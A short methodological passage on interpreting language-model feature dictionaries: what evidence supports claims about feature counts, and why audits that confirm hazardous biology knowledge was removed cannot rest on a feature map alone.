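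To claim that a model has twice as many physics features as biology features, a researcher needs to estimate precision and recall for both clusters, and the result should hold at more than one dictionary width. This comparison covers only features, so showing what the model knows also requires testing it with questions. Showing that the model uses a cluster requires testing it with that cluster switched off.

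Audits that check a model for dangerous knowledge, or confirm its removal, need the most evidence because a missed feature could lead to a false assurance. Suppose a company retrains a model to remove hazardous biology and then presents a map without a cluster for it. The model might still have the knowledge, which could be too rare for the dictionary to capture, spread across general biology features, or in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the company reused the dictionary from before the retraining, the old features may also no longer fit the model. An auditor could use the map to choose topics for questioning, but would have to base the verdict on the model's answers, including those given after determined attempts to elicit the knowledge.
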